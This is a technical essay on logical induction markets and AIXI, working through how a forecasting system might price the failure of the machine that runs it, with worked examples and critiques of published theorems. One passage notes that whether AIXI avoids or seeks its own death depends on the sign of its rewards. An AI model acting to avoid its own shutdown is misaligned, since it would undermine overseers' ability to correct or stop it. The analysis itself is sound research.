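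If a claim never settles, a share in it is always valued at 1 in some worlds and 0 in others. A trader who buys one share a day at a steady 0.20 is, after n days, ahead by 0.80n in some worlds and behind by 0.20n in others. This trader doesn't exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit. But if the price kept falling so that the trader could buy shares forever while spending a total of only 1, its losses would be capped at 1 and its possible gains would be unlimited. It would then exploit the market without ever collecting anything. Unlike a bookmaker who never expects to pay, a logical inductor can't offer arbitrary odds on such a claim, because traders' gains on paper count against it.

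Other algorithms can also be logical inductors, but they all behave like a market of this kind. Given any prices that satisfy the criterion, one can add an extra trader that takes the other side of every trade the firm makes. The firm's gains have an upper limit, so the extra trader's losses do too, and with a large enough budget it can keep trading forever. Their trades then cancel out at exactly the given prices.

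### A mispriced claim

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to confirm it for a particular input is to run the program, which takes ten days. On day n the market opens trading on the claim "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" at a price of 0.60.

A trader buys one share of each new claim. By day 10 it has spent 6 and nothing has settled, so in its worst plausible world it is down by 6. From then on one claim settles in its favour each day, for a gain of 0.40, while ten shares remain unsettled. Its worst-case net worth on day n is

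0.40 × (n − 10) − 6 = 0.40n − 10.

The trader breaks even on day 25 and is ahead by at least 30 on day 100. It never risks more than 6 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 0.60.

To see how the price would change, suppose that only two traders are active and that each claim settles before the next one opens. Trader A has noticed the pattern and orders (1 − p) shares for each dollar it owns. Trader B treats every claim as a coin toss and orders (0.5 − p) for each dollar. If A has w dollars and B has v, their orders cancel when

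p = (w + 0.5v) / (w + v).

The price is the average of what the two traders think the claim is worth, weighted by how much money each has. If A starts with 1 dollar and B with 4, the first price is 0.60. A buys 0.4 of a share from B. When the claim turns out to be true, A gains 0.16 dollars from B.

| Claims settled | A's money | B's money | Price of the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
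| 1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

The full algorithm has many more traders and more complicated budget rules, but it works in much the same way. Traders that bet on a real pattern gain money and move prices to reflect it, while traders that bet on a false one run out of money.

### Prices that converge without reaching certainty

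Most theorems about logical inductors have proofs of the same form. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them, but no such trader exists.

The simplest case is *convergence*, which means that the price of every claim approaches a limit. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying a share each time the price swung low and selling it each time it swung high. These limits also obey the rules of probability. For instance, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, and every theorem has probability 1.

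For claims that never settle, the most important result is *non-dogmatism*. A claim's price doesn't approach 0 unless the deductive process refutes the claim, or 1 unless the process proves it. If the price of a claim that is never refuted did approach 0, a trader with 1 dollar could buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on. After ten purchases, it would have spent just under 1 dollar and would own ten shares, worth 10 dollars in any plausible world where the claim is true. Such a world always exists because the claim is never refuted, so the trader's possible gains have no limit. The proof depends on counting the value of these shares in plausible worlds, even though they never pay out.

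Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the limiting price of such a claim is at least some constant times 1/2^c, where c is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the claim, so this lower bound is higher for simpler claims. The same idea lets the market predict observations if its language contains a series of yes-or-no symbols that the axioms don't mention. The limiting prices then predict at least as well, up to a constant factor, as Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, an uncomputable forecaster that weights every program by its simplicity.

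These guarantees apply, for example, to a computation that never stops. A logical inductor puts a price on "this computation will eventually stop", even though that claim was not an event in de Finetti's sense. If the axioms can't prove that the computation runs forever, the price stays above 0 for good. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "it stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0.

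### Patterns, frequencies and calibration

A program that waited for proofs could also eventually assign probability 1 to every theorem, but a logical inductor learns faster. Suppose an efficient program can write out a series of claims, one for each day, and the deductive process eventually proves them all. Then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1, however long its proof takes to appear. This property is called *provability induction*, and the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 illustrates it. If the process will instead refute every claim in the series, the price approaches 0.

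If no efficient trader can find a pattern in which claims of a given kind are true, the market's prices for them approach the frequency with which they are true. For example, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 0.10 for digits of π so far along that no efficient trader can predict them.

Logical inductors are also *calibrated*. If the market gives infinitely many claims in a series a price near 0.80, and the share of them that are true approaches a limit, then that limit is about 80%. This theorem covers only claims that the deductive process eventually proves or refutes, because a claim that never settles has no outcome to compare with its price.

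### Prices about the market's own prices

The market is itself a computation, so the language can describe it, and traders can buy and sell claims such as "the price of this claim today is between 0.60 and 0.70". A logical inductor learns to price these claims close to 1 when they are true and close to 0 when they are false, except when the price they describe is right on the edge of the range.

Continuity deals with the paradoxical cases. For a series of sentences of the form "my price today is below 0.80", the price approaches 0.80. Traders would buy if the price were clearly lower, because the sentence would be true, and sell if it were clearly higher, because the sentence would be false. The price ends up so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below.

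A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Today's price for a claim comes to equal the market's expectation of the price on a later day. If the market gives even odds that the later price will be 0.90 or 0.30, today's price should be about 0.60. Roughly, the probability of a claim, given that its later price will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if the current price is low. Self-referential sentences are again a partial exception, since their later prices may be predictably wrong. The later prices in these theorems are values of a mathematical function, so they exist whether or not any machine lasts long enough to compute them.

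The market can answer other questions that begin with "suppose" by using conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. If B is consistent with the axioms, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for a world in which B is an extra axiom, with the same guarantees. If the axioms refute B, its price approaches 0 and the guarantees no longer hold.

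### Guarantees only in the limit

A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. Traders can gain only a finite amount from finitely many days of bad prices, and the criterion rules out only unlimited gains. The criterion alone therefore does not constrain the price of any claim on any particular day. A market that stops after a thousand days could have posted any prices on all of them.

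No program can compute in general how long the prices take to become good. Suppose a program could compute, for every claim and every level below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the price must stay above that level if the claim is provable. We could then search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after one of these deadlines on which the price was too low. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable claim stays short of 1. This would give us a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists for axioms that can describe computer programs.

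The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders, works out the worst plausible outcome for each, and searches for prices by trial and error. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its runtime as "abysmal" and say they did not design it for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run either but is a useful standard for practical methods.

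That hope has been hard to fulfil, partly because the criterion is demanding. The nth digit of π can be computed in polynomial time, so a trader can compute it on day n and bet on it. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to give the correct digit by day n, even though there is no known shortcut for predicting it and a sensible forecaster short of time might assign each possible digit 10%. The algorithm also can't save time by leaving out traders late in the list. Their weights are tiny, but an unlimited gain multiplied by a tiny weight is still unlimited, so any trader the algorithm ignored might be able to exploit it. A criterion limited to simple traders might be easier to approximate, but some of the theorems would no longer hold.

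The order of the list affects the early prices too. The version of the first trader with a budget of 1 has a weight of 1/4, while the same version of the thirtieth has a weight of about one in two billion. If only the thirtieth trader exploits a pattern, the market may misprice that pattern for a very long time. Any order satisfies the criterion, so the choice is arbitrary, much like a Bayesian's choice of prior. An agent that made its decisions with such a market might keep choosing a worse option because of the order. Evidence eventually corrects the bias for claims that settle. If a claim never settles, non-dogmatism only keeps its limiting price away from 0 and 1, which seems to leave room for two logical inductors to disagree forever.

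### Objections to the criterion itself

A logical inductor's limiting prices would fail the criterion if the market posted them every day from the start. Suppose the axioms place no constraints on a series of yes-or-no symbols. The prices of the 1,024 possible patterns for the first ten symbols add up to $1, so at least one pattern costs no more than $1/1,024. A trader can spend $1 on each pattern in turn, selling its old shares before buying new ones. Since the prices never change, each sale returns the full dollar. When the trader reaches the cheapest ten-symbol pattern, it owns at least 1,024 shares, and in a world where that pattern is correct, it is ahead by at least $1,023. It can repeat this with longer patterns, so its possible gains have no limit although it never risks more than $1.

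Most people would not call these prices irrational. The trader looks successful only because the criterion counts its best plausible world, even if the prices give that world less than a one in a thousand chance. The algorithm's market avoids the problem because its prices can move in response to the trader's orders. Still, the example suggests that the criterion requires more than good final beliefs, and that it could reasonably treat unsettled shares differently.

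*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) raises a different objection, that logical induction is "theory-dependent". It says the deductive process assumes a set of axioms, and nothing in the market explains why anyone should believe them. Ideally, the paper argues, we would trust formal theories because they make money on the market. It adds that logical induction doesn't extend readily beyond formal logic, and it proposes a rival market whose prices are also safe from exploitation.

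Part of this objection seems too strong. A logical inductor can learn to assign high probability to the claim that axioms stronger than its own produce no contradiction within any computable length of proof, and the deductive process can list observations as well as theorems. But the market treats everything the process lists as true, and it cannot settle a claim that the process never reaches. The choice of what to list therefore determines which prices are ever tested.

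## How an internal market prices the end of the machine that runs it

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors for mathematical claims, not empirical ones like "the server will fail tomorrow." But they point out that the method needs only some basic claims that can be true or false and a process that reports facts about them. The claims could be about the pixels of a webcam image, or about both pixels and mathematics. They left this idea for later work. Nobody seems to have published an account of a logical inductor that forecasts its own destruction, so conclusions about one have to be inferred from theorems proved for other purposes.

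### The prices and the machine that computes them

"The market" can mean either a mathematical function that gives a list of prices for every day number, or a program that computes this function on a particular machine. A fire can destroy the machine but not the function, just as burning a calculator doesn't change the value of 7 × 8.

The market's algorithm finishes its calculation for every day number, so "The algorithm produces prices for day 1,000" is a theorem, and the price of that claim approaches 1. A program that could describe itself only as this algorithm would become almost certain that it will never end.

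The claim it needs is about hardware. Suppose the market's language contains one new symbol for each day, which is true if the server is running at the start of that day. The axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute these symbols. The deductive process also lists the rule that a server that has stopped never restarts. "The server has stopped by day t" then means that the symbol for day t is false, and "the server will stop some day" means that at least one of the symbols is false. (A day here is one round of trading. The rounds of the full algorithm soon take far longer than a calendar day, so the server example assumes a much faster market.)

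### Facts that stop arriving

The deductive process is also a function that assigns a list to every day, including the days after the server has stopped. The contents of those later lists depend on who keeps the records. An engineer keeping records in the next building can add "the server has stopped" to the list. If the server keeps the only records, no new observation reaches the list after the server's last day.

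Suppose the server keeps the records and fails during day 20. The records then contain reports that it was running on days 1 to 20, and nothing about day 21. The market can therefore receive confirmation that the server was still running on a given day, but never that it had stopped by then. The missing report for day 21 doesn't prove that the server stopped, because it's still plausible that the server was running and the report was lost.

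In theory, a designer could remove this asymmetry with a rule that whenever the log has no entry for a day, the next list includes the claim that the server had stopped by that day. Every ticket on the server failing by a given date would then have a defined settlement, but the server could never carry out the settlements that pay.

None of these arrangements changes the prices the server computes. The algorithm's prices for a day depend only on the lists up to that day, and those lists are the same under every arrangement until the server stops. The server's forecast of its own end is therefore the same even if an engineer will pay the winning tickets afterwards.

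The arrangements do change the prices that the function gives for later days. With an engineer's records, the price of "the server had stopped by day 21" approaches 1. With only the server's own log, the process never proves or refutes the claim, so its price approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who continued the calculation on another machine, using only that log, would keep assigning an intermediate probability to the server's having stopped, even though it already had.

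### Claims that only a survivor can settle

If a *verifiable* claim is true, someone will find that out, and if a *falsifiable* claim is false, someone will find that out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* gives "Bob will die" as a verifiable claim and "Bob is immortal" as a falsifiable one. Both labels are correct only if the market outlives Bob. If Bob's own brain ran the market, nobody in it could verify that he had died.

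The same change happens when the server, rather than the engineer, keeps the records:

| Claim | What the engineer can find out | What the server can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The server is running on day 30 | whether it is true or false | only that it is true |
| The server has stopped by day 30 | whether it is true or false | only that it is false |
| The server will stop some day | only that it is true | neither |
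| The server will run forever | only that it is false | neither |

An ordinary ticket works for a verifiable claim because it pays 1 when someone verifies the claim. For a falsifiable claim, the paper proposes a ticket that pays 1 immediately, but the holder must repay the 1 if the claim turns out to be false. This kind of ticket seems to suit the claim "The server has stopped by day 30", which is falsifiable from the server's point of view. At a price of 0.05, the buyer receives a net 0.95 today and owes 1 if the server is still running on day 30. This is the same arrangement as Garett Jones's bet on the end of the world, but without interest.

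Early payment helps a person who can spend the money before the world ends. A simulated trader can use money only to influence later prices, and a logical inductor's budget rules are based on the worst plausible world, in which this trader has 0.95 and owes 1. That is a loss of 0.05, the same as if it had bought an ordinary ticket. The trader can't use the 0.95 to make larger bets, so early payment gives it no extra influence. If the rules did let it use the money, it might be unable to repay.

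### Tickets that work like options

If a repair is possible, even the engineer has difficulty telling whether the server has stopped for good, because someone might restart it next year. Stopping for good then means that after some day the server never runs again, and no observation can verify or falsify this.

If the market settled the claim from the records so far, it would always treat the claim as true, even if the server ran every day. On day 100, for example, it would check whether the records contain some day after which the server has not run. Day 100 itself always meets that test, because the records contain no later days. The paper gives an abstract version of this counterexample and proves that no computable payment rule can approach the right answer for every claim made up of "for some" and "for all".

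It proposes turning the ticket into a game. The holder of a ticket on a "for some" claim can exchange it for a ticket on finitely many cases of their choice. The holder of a ticket on a "for all" claim must exchange it for a ticket on finitely many cases that an opponent chooses. Each exchange removes one "for some" or "for all", until an observation can settle what is left.

For example, the holder of a ticket on "the server has stopped for good" might name day 100. This turns the ticket into a bet that "the server never runs after day 100". The opponent might then name days 150 and 5,000, and the ticket pays 1 if the server is off on both. If the server stopped for good on day 90, the holder wins whatever days the opponent names. If the server runs every day, the opponent can win by naming any day after the one the holder chose.

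The paper's main theorem is that a claim's price approaches 1 if the holder has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and 0 if the opponent has such a strategy. Applied to the server, the theorem implies that the price would eventually approach the correct value whether or not the server had stopped for good.

However, the theorem assumes that every basic fact eventually reaches the market, including whether the server is running on day 5,000. This can be true for the engineer's market, but not for a market that runs only on the server if the server has stopped for good by then. The proof also seems to have a gap. The rules let a player pass to give a slow strategy time to choose its move, and nothing appears to prevent a player from passing forever. The holder of a ticket on doom could therefore keep postponing the date, and the opponent would never collect.

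The paper also defines exploitation differently from Garrabrant and colleagues. Under its definition, a trader exploits the market only if the trader's cash grows without limit, and a ticket on the server's end never brings in cash on the server itself. The market could therefore give such tickets away every day without anyone exploiting it. A logical inductor can't do this with tickets on "the server will stop some day", because its criterion counts the paper value of unsettled tickets.

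### A market of two traders

The server from the earlier example has an even chance of being faulty, and a faulty server has a hazard of 10% a day. Suppose its market has only two traders, with equal wealth. Trader F believes the server is faulty, and Trader S believes it is sound.

Each day the traders spend all their wealth on tickets for the next day, dividing it according to their beliefs. F spends 10% on tickets that pay if the server fails and 90% on tickets that pay if it survives. S spends everything on survival. (Gamblers call this Kelly betting, and it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the beliefs are correct.)

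If the total wealth is 1, each trader starts with 0.50. Together they spend 0.05 on failure and 0.95 on survival. The winning tickets have to pay out the total of 1, so there is one ticket of each kind, priced at 0.05 for failure and 0.95 for survival. The price of failure is again the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

If the server survives the day, F spent 0.45 on survival at a price of 0.95, so it receives 0.45/0.95, or about 0.474. S receives 0.50/0.95, or about 0.526. These are also the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a faulty and a sound server after one day of survival. After n days, F's share of the wealth is

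0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1).

| Days survived | F's share of the wealth | Price of failure the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the server fails after 20 days, F holds the only winning ticket and is entitled to all the wealth in the market, but the program that would transfer the money has stopped. The server therefore only ever transfers money from F to S, which looks like a bias even though the prices follow Bayes' rule.

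This market is much simpler than a logical inductor. Its traders hold only two opinions about the hazard, so the market can't learn that the hazard is really 3%. They also follow a fixed rule and settle up every day, while traders in a logical inductor can respond to prices in any continuous way and hold unsettled tickets indefinitely.

The two markets also differ in their long-run price for "the server will stop some day". A faulty server is certain to fail eventually, so the two-trader price equals F's share of the wealth. If the server keeps running, that price falls from 50% to 10.8% after 20 days and then approaches 0, which can't happen in a logical inductor.

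### If the server runs forever

Suppose the server never fails. A report of its survival on each day eventually enters the list of facts, so for any particular day the price of "the server has stopped by then" approaches 0. Provability induction implies that the price on day n of "the server has stopped by day 10n" also approaches 0. The market therefore assigns a probability approaching 1 to the server lasting at least ten times as long as it already has, and the same holds for a thousand times or any other computable multiple.

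But no finite number of reports refutes "the server will stop some day", so non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of this claim above 0. This is strange, because the claim that the server will stop on any particular day has a limiting price of 0. By contrast, if an ordinary Bayesian gave the server some chance of running forever, their probability that it would ever stop would approach 0 as the server survived.

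The leftover probability belongs to plausible worlds in which the server stops "some day" but not on any day one could name. The same happens with a computation that runs forever when the axioms can't prove that it does. The non-zero price of eventual destruction therefore doesn't measure the risk of failure on any given day, and it would be of no use in deciding when to buy a new server.

If the server runs forever, the daily price of a ticket on it failing by the next day must also fall fast enough that the sum of these prices is finite. A trader could sell one such ticket every day. It would never have more than one ticket outstanding, so it would risk at most 1, and it would keep the price of every ticket. If the sum were infinite, the trader's gains would grow without limit, which can't happen against a logical inductor.

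This rules out a constant price of 5%. It also rules out prices that fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum grows without limit, though it reaches only about 13 after a million days. Prices in the two-trader market fall fast enough that a trader who sold a ticket every day forever would collect about 0.68 in total.

### If the server stops

The criterion places no limits on finitely many days of prices, so a server that stops after 1,000 days could have priced its failure the next day at 0% every day, or at 99% every day. The criterion constrains these prices only if the server never stops, in which case every claim that it will stop by a particular day is false.

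The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is more restrictive than the criterion, because its budgets and weights limit how much each trader can have gained by any given day. These limits follow from how the algorithm combines traders, though they aren't a published result about destruction. The trading firm never gains more than 1, and the rest of the firm can't lose more than 2, so any one version of a trader can contribute at most 3. If the trader that sells a ticket every day is fifth on the list, its version with a budget of 2 has a weight of 1/128, so its own gains can't exceed 3 × 128 = 384.

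Excluding the first few days, before the trader joins, the daily prices of next-day failure can't add up to more than 384 over the server's life either. At a constant price of 5%, they would reach this limit after 7,680 days, or about 21 years.

There is also a lower limit. Suppose a trader in the same position on the list spends 1/(n(n + 1)) on day n on tickets that the server will fail by the next day. Its spending adds up to less than 1, however long it continues. At a price of p, it buys 1/(n(n + 1)p) tickets, all of which would be worth 1 if the server failed. Since the trader can't be ahead by more than 384 in any plausible world, it can hold at most 385 tickets, so

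p ≥ 1 / (385 × n(n + 1)).

On day 20 this lower limit is about 0.0006%, while the price in the two-trader market is about 1.1%. The algorithm therefore can't assign zero probability to its own end, even in a short run, but its price could still be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. A trader further down the list would give a weaker limit. A sensible price has to come from the information available to the traders.

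### Learning from other machines

Failures of other servers are the most obvious source of information. The market survives them, so it can receive reports of them in full. If a series of claims such as "server 1 fails in its first month" and "server 2 fails in its first month" has no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the market learns to price them at the observed frequency.

That theorem covers only series in which the process eventually proves or refutes every claim, so it doesn't apply to a claim that never settles. One exception among infinitely many claims also has no effect on a long-run frequency. The theorem is therefore not enough reason for the market to treat its own server like the others.

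Suppose every server of a certain model has a 10% chance of failing each day. Trader General applies this probability to every server, while Trader Exception applies it to every server except the one that runs the market, which it considers perfectly safe. No amount of data from other servers can show which trader is right, because both make the same predictions about those servers. But each day the market's own server survives, the ratio of Exception's wealth to General's is multiplied by 1/0.9.

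General's main advantage is its simpler rule. If simpler programs come first on the list and Exception is 20 places further down, Exception starts with about a millionth of General's weight. Under the betting rule from the two-trader market, Exception would need 132 days of survival to overtake General, and a server with a 10% daily hazard has less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long.

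But the logical induction criterion allows any order. If Exception came first, the market would start out almost certain that its own server was safe, and reports of failures elsewhere would never correct it. Inferring the risk to one's own machine from failures of other machines therefore depends on assuming from the start that similar machines behave alike. People make the same assumption when they use mortality tables to estimate their own chance of dying.

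### Working from parts to the whole

Physical theory can connect the server's permanent failure to events the server has survived. Suppose the server has two cooling pumps and needs only one to keep running. Each pump fails on about one day in ten, and an engineer repairs it overnight. If both fail on the same day, the server overheats and stops for good.

The deductive process can list as a rule that if both pumps fail today, the server stops today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to set prices that respect such relationships, as long as an efficient program can write them out. The price of "the server stops today" should then be at least as high as the price of "both pumps fail today".

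Suppose a ticket on the server stopping is priced at 0.002 and a ticket on both pumps failing is priced at 0.010. A trader can buy the first, sell the second, and keep 0.008. If both pumps fail, the server stops and the two payouts cancel out. If neither event happens, both tickets are worthless. If the server stops for some other reason, the trader is owed 1 in addition to the 0.008.

The trader therefore gains at least 0.008 on every day that the server survives, and it doesn't need to collect anything after the server's end. Its purchases also push up the price of that event. Ordinary bets on destruction can't correct a price that is too low, because they lose money on every day that the market can settle, but a logical link makes the correction profitable.

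The trader still relies on the price of both pumps failing, which is hard to learn on this server. If each pump fails on 10% of days, both could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 10% of days. The figure is 1% if the failures are independent, but could be close to 10% if both pumps usually fail because of a fault in the same power supply. The server's log will never contain a complete day on which both pumps failed, so a trader who bets that this never happens will never lose a settled bet.

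Pricing the event therefore requires breaking it down further or finding evidence elsewhere. Engineers could test the power supply in a workshop, where a double failure destroys nothing important, or consult the records of other servers with the same pumps. A theory connects this evidence to the server's end, but it can't supply a probability if every observation of the crucial combination would have been fatal.

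### Selling before the end

A trader can also profit from a ticket before settlement by selling it at a higher price. Suppose a ticket on "the server has stopped by day 30" costs 0.05 on day 1, and a trader buys one after noticing a slight vibration in one of the pumps. On day 10 the vibration gets worse, other traders become worried and the price rises to 0.20. The trader sells and gains 0.15 while the server is still running. Resale therefore rewards traders who spot warning signs early.

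In principle, a market could work entirely in this way, with no claim ever settling. A trader's wealth would be its cash plus the current market value of its holdings, so traders would gain wealth by predicting price changes. New evidence would affect prices through the traders who respond to it, and observing the outcome would be just one of many reasons for a price to move.

But resale doesn't explain why the price should be 0.20 rather than 0.02. Whoever buys the ticket on day 10 has to resell it before day 30, because by then either the server is still running and the ticket is worthless, or the server has stopped and there is no market to sell it in. A trader who cared only about usable cash would therefore pay nothing for the ticket on day 29. Knowing this, such a trader would pay nothing on day 28 either, and the same reasoning leads back to a price of 0 on day 1.

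A logical inductor avoids this because it counts the ticket as worth 1 in the plausible worlds where the server stops. In a market without settlement, something else has to support the price, such as a very wealthy trader. *What happens with logical induction when* (Hobson, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly asks whether a logical inductor could do without its theorem prover if certain programs in the market had unlimited funds. One such program might push the price of each claim towards 1 minus the price of its negation, and would be allowed to lose up to n on day n.

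In reply, Mark Xu guessed that this was basically right, but added that traders have to respond continuously to prices, so a single program couldn't hold a price exactly in place. Holding it there would take an infinite family of programs or funds that grow without limit. Xu also thought that if the programs represented contradictory axioms, there might be no price at which trading stopped.

The same device could support a price for the server's end. An engineer could give unlimited funds to a program that buys tickets on the server failing the next day whenever they cost less than 0.10, and sells them whenever they cost more. The price would then stay very close to 10%. But this would be the engineer's estimate, and trading could not correct it. If a colleague funded another program to hold the price at 1%, the two programs would trade with each other without limit at every price in between.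 Resale can spread information through a market, but the market still needs evidence from other machines or from theory to find the right price.

### A successor that settles the accounts

Suppose the server saves a copy of the market every night, including each trader's money and tickets. When the server fails, an engineer loads the copy onto a new machine and adds the failure to the list of facts. The new machine then pays the winning tickets.

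If the server in the two-trader market fails after 20 days, F now collects all the wealth, because S considered failure impossible. A less extreme version of S that put the hazard at 0.1% a day would have about 89% of the wealth before the failure and about 7.5% after it, so a single settled failure can outweigh many days of survival.

The payment comes too late to improve the first server's forecasts, but it improves the new machine's forecasts if the same traders go on to bet on that machine's failure. After many replacements, the traders that have predicted failures well will hold most of the wealth, so prices will reflect what happened to the machines that once ran the market. Exception would lose money in such a market, because it would have bet on the safety of every server that failed while running the market.

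The arrangement also changes what counts as the forecaster. If the forecaster is the program, and the program continues on the new machine, then the failure interrupted the forecaster rather than ending it. The program could learn from the failure, much as the engineer in the next building could.

A successor can settle bets on an event only if it survives that event. If the engineer keeps copies in two cities and a fire destroys one, the other can record the loss and price it as an ordinary event. The terminal event is now the loss of both copies at once, which no copy can record. The market can price it only from data on other pairs of sites or from what the two sites share, such as a power grid.

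## Missing probability as the chance of death in universal learning agents

An internal market can assign a probability to its server's failure only if its language contains a claim about the server. AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, has no such claim. But the probabilities it assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability may be the chance that no observation will come.

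### Programs that fall silent

In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output percepts, sometimes using random numbers. Each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its starting weight. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward.

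Some of these programs stop printing. For example, a program might print ten percepts and then search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture before printing the eleventh. If the conjecture is true, the program never prints the eleventh percept. Watching the program doesn't show whether it has stopped printing for good, since a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print something on the next.

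We cannot leave out all the programs whose probabilities don't always add up to 1, because no algorithm can determine which programs those are, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The best we can do is run all the programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that has printed a given history. The total rises towards the right value, but we can never tell from it how much of the remainder belongs to slow programs and how much to programs that have stopped printing for good.

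AIXI's beliefs therefore form a *semimeasure*. Leaving the agent's actions aside, a semimeasure ν gives each history h a value ν(h), the probability that events begin with h, and it has to satisfy

ν(h) ≥ ν(he₁) + ν(he₂) + …,

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the possible next percepts. For an ordinary probability distribution the two sides would be equal.

### Reading the shortfall as death

The *measure loss* after history h and action a is

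L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum covers every possible next percept e. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that this is the probability that the agent dies at that point. AIXI's policy is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If the percept doesn't arrive, the rule has nothing to work on, so the agent neither observes nor acts again.

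Suppose that AIXI somehow runs on the server from the earlier examples and receives one temperature reading a day, either normal or hot. It has only two hypotheses, with equal weight. (The percentages for the readings are invented.)

| Hypothesis | Weight | Normal | Hot | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound server | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Faulty server | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Mixture | | 65% | 30% | 5% |

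The mixture's probabilities for the two readings add up to 0.95, so the measure loss is 0.05. This is also the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the server is destroyed that day. If the first reading is hot, the weight of the faulty hypothesis rises to 67% and the next day's measure loss rises to 6.7%. If the reading is normal, the next day's measure loss falls to 3.8%.

Death could also be modeled as a special percept that repeats forever once it arrives. Martin and colleagues show how to convert any environment with measure loss into one where the missing probability becomes the probability of this death percept, so the total is 1 again. They prove that every policy has the same expected reward in both versions if the death percept carries a reward of 0. Whether AIXI avoids or seeks death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are positive or negative. The equivalence also means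 that an agent doesn't need an explicit concept of death to account for the chance of dying.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this reading is mathematically sound. For any semimeasure that starts from a total of 1, exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits it. The probability that events end exactly after h is ν(h) minus the total for all the ways of continuing h by one step. On the faulty server, the probability of ending is 0.10 on the first day, 0.09 on the second, and 0.081 on the third. Over all days, these probabilities add up to 1, so infinite histories have probability 0. For the mixture, infinite histories have probability one half.

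Interpreting missing probability as the chance of death may be wrong even if it is sound. A program may stop producing output because it is stuck in a calculation unrelated to any danger to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they explore treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

### The safe twin

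Martin and colleagues call an environment *safe* if it has no measure loss after any history, and *risky* otherwise. They first prove that in a safe, computable environment, AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. This follows from an older result that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities. In a safe environment, the true probabilities of the possible percepts add up to 1, so the sum of AIXI's probabilities must converge to 1.

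The older result also limits the sum of AIXI's expected squared prediction errors over its lifetime to at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected number of cycles in which a prediction is off by more than 0.1 is below 70,000.

Every risky environment has a safe twin, in which each percept's probability is divided by the total probability of all the percepts. The twin of the faulty server gives a normal reading with probability 0.50/0.90, or 56%, and a hot one with probability 0.40/0.90, or 44%. It gives normal and hot readings in the same ratio as the faulty server but never fails.

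No reading can raise AIXI's odds on the faulty server against its safe twin. Those odds fall by a tenth each time AIXI survives a day with a 10% hazard. Only AIXI's death would raise them, and AIXI cannot update on its own death. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that in any risky environment, the weight of the true hypothesis relative to its safe twin never rises, and that it falls whenever the agent survives a danger. They conclude that the more risk AIXI has survived, the more confident it becomes that it was never at risk.

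The theorem compares only two hypotheses, however, and AIXI's overall estimate of its chance of death can rise after it survives. Suppose the starting weights are 50% for the sound server, 45% for the faulty one and 5% for the faulty one's twin. The measure loss is 4.5%. After AIXI survives a day and gets a hot reading, the odds on the faulty server against its twin drop from 9 to 8.1, as the theorem requires. But hot readings are much less common on a sound server, so the weight of the faulty hypothesis rises to 60% and the measure loss to 6.0%.

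### The limit theorem under a constant hazard

Martin and colleagues showed in 2016 that, even in a risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle goes to 0 over time with probability 1. They add that this happens regardless of the true probability of death.

The faulty server is a good test of that claim. Its hazard is 10% every day, so the chance of surviving n days is 0.9ⁿ, and the chance of surviving forever is 0. The theorem describes what happens as the number of days grows without limit, but on this server, with probability 1, the history ends after finitely many days. The theorem is therefore only vacuously true here, and the same reasoning would also "prove" that AIXI's estimate rises to 50%.

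The proof has the same limitation. It shows that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's have a finite expected total. This expectation weights each day by the chance of reaching it, and on the faulty server those chances add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The expected total would therefore be finite even if AIXI's predictions never moved towards the twin's.

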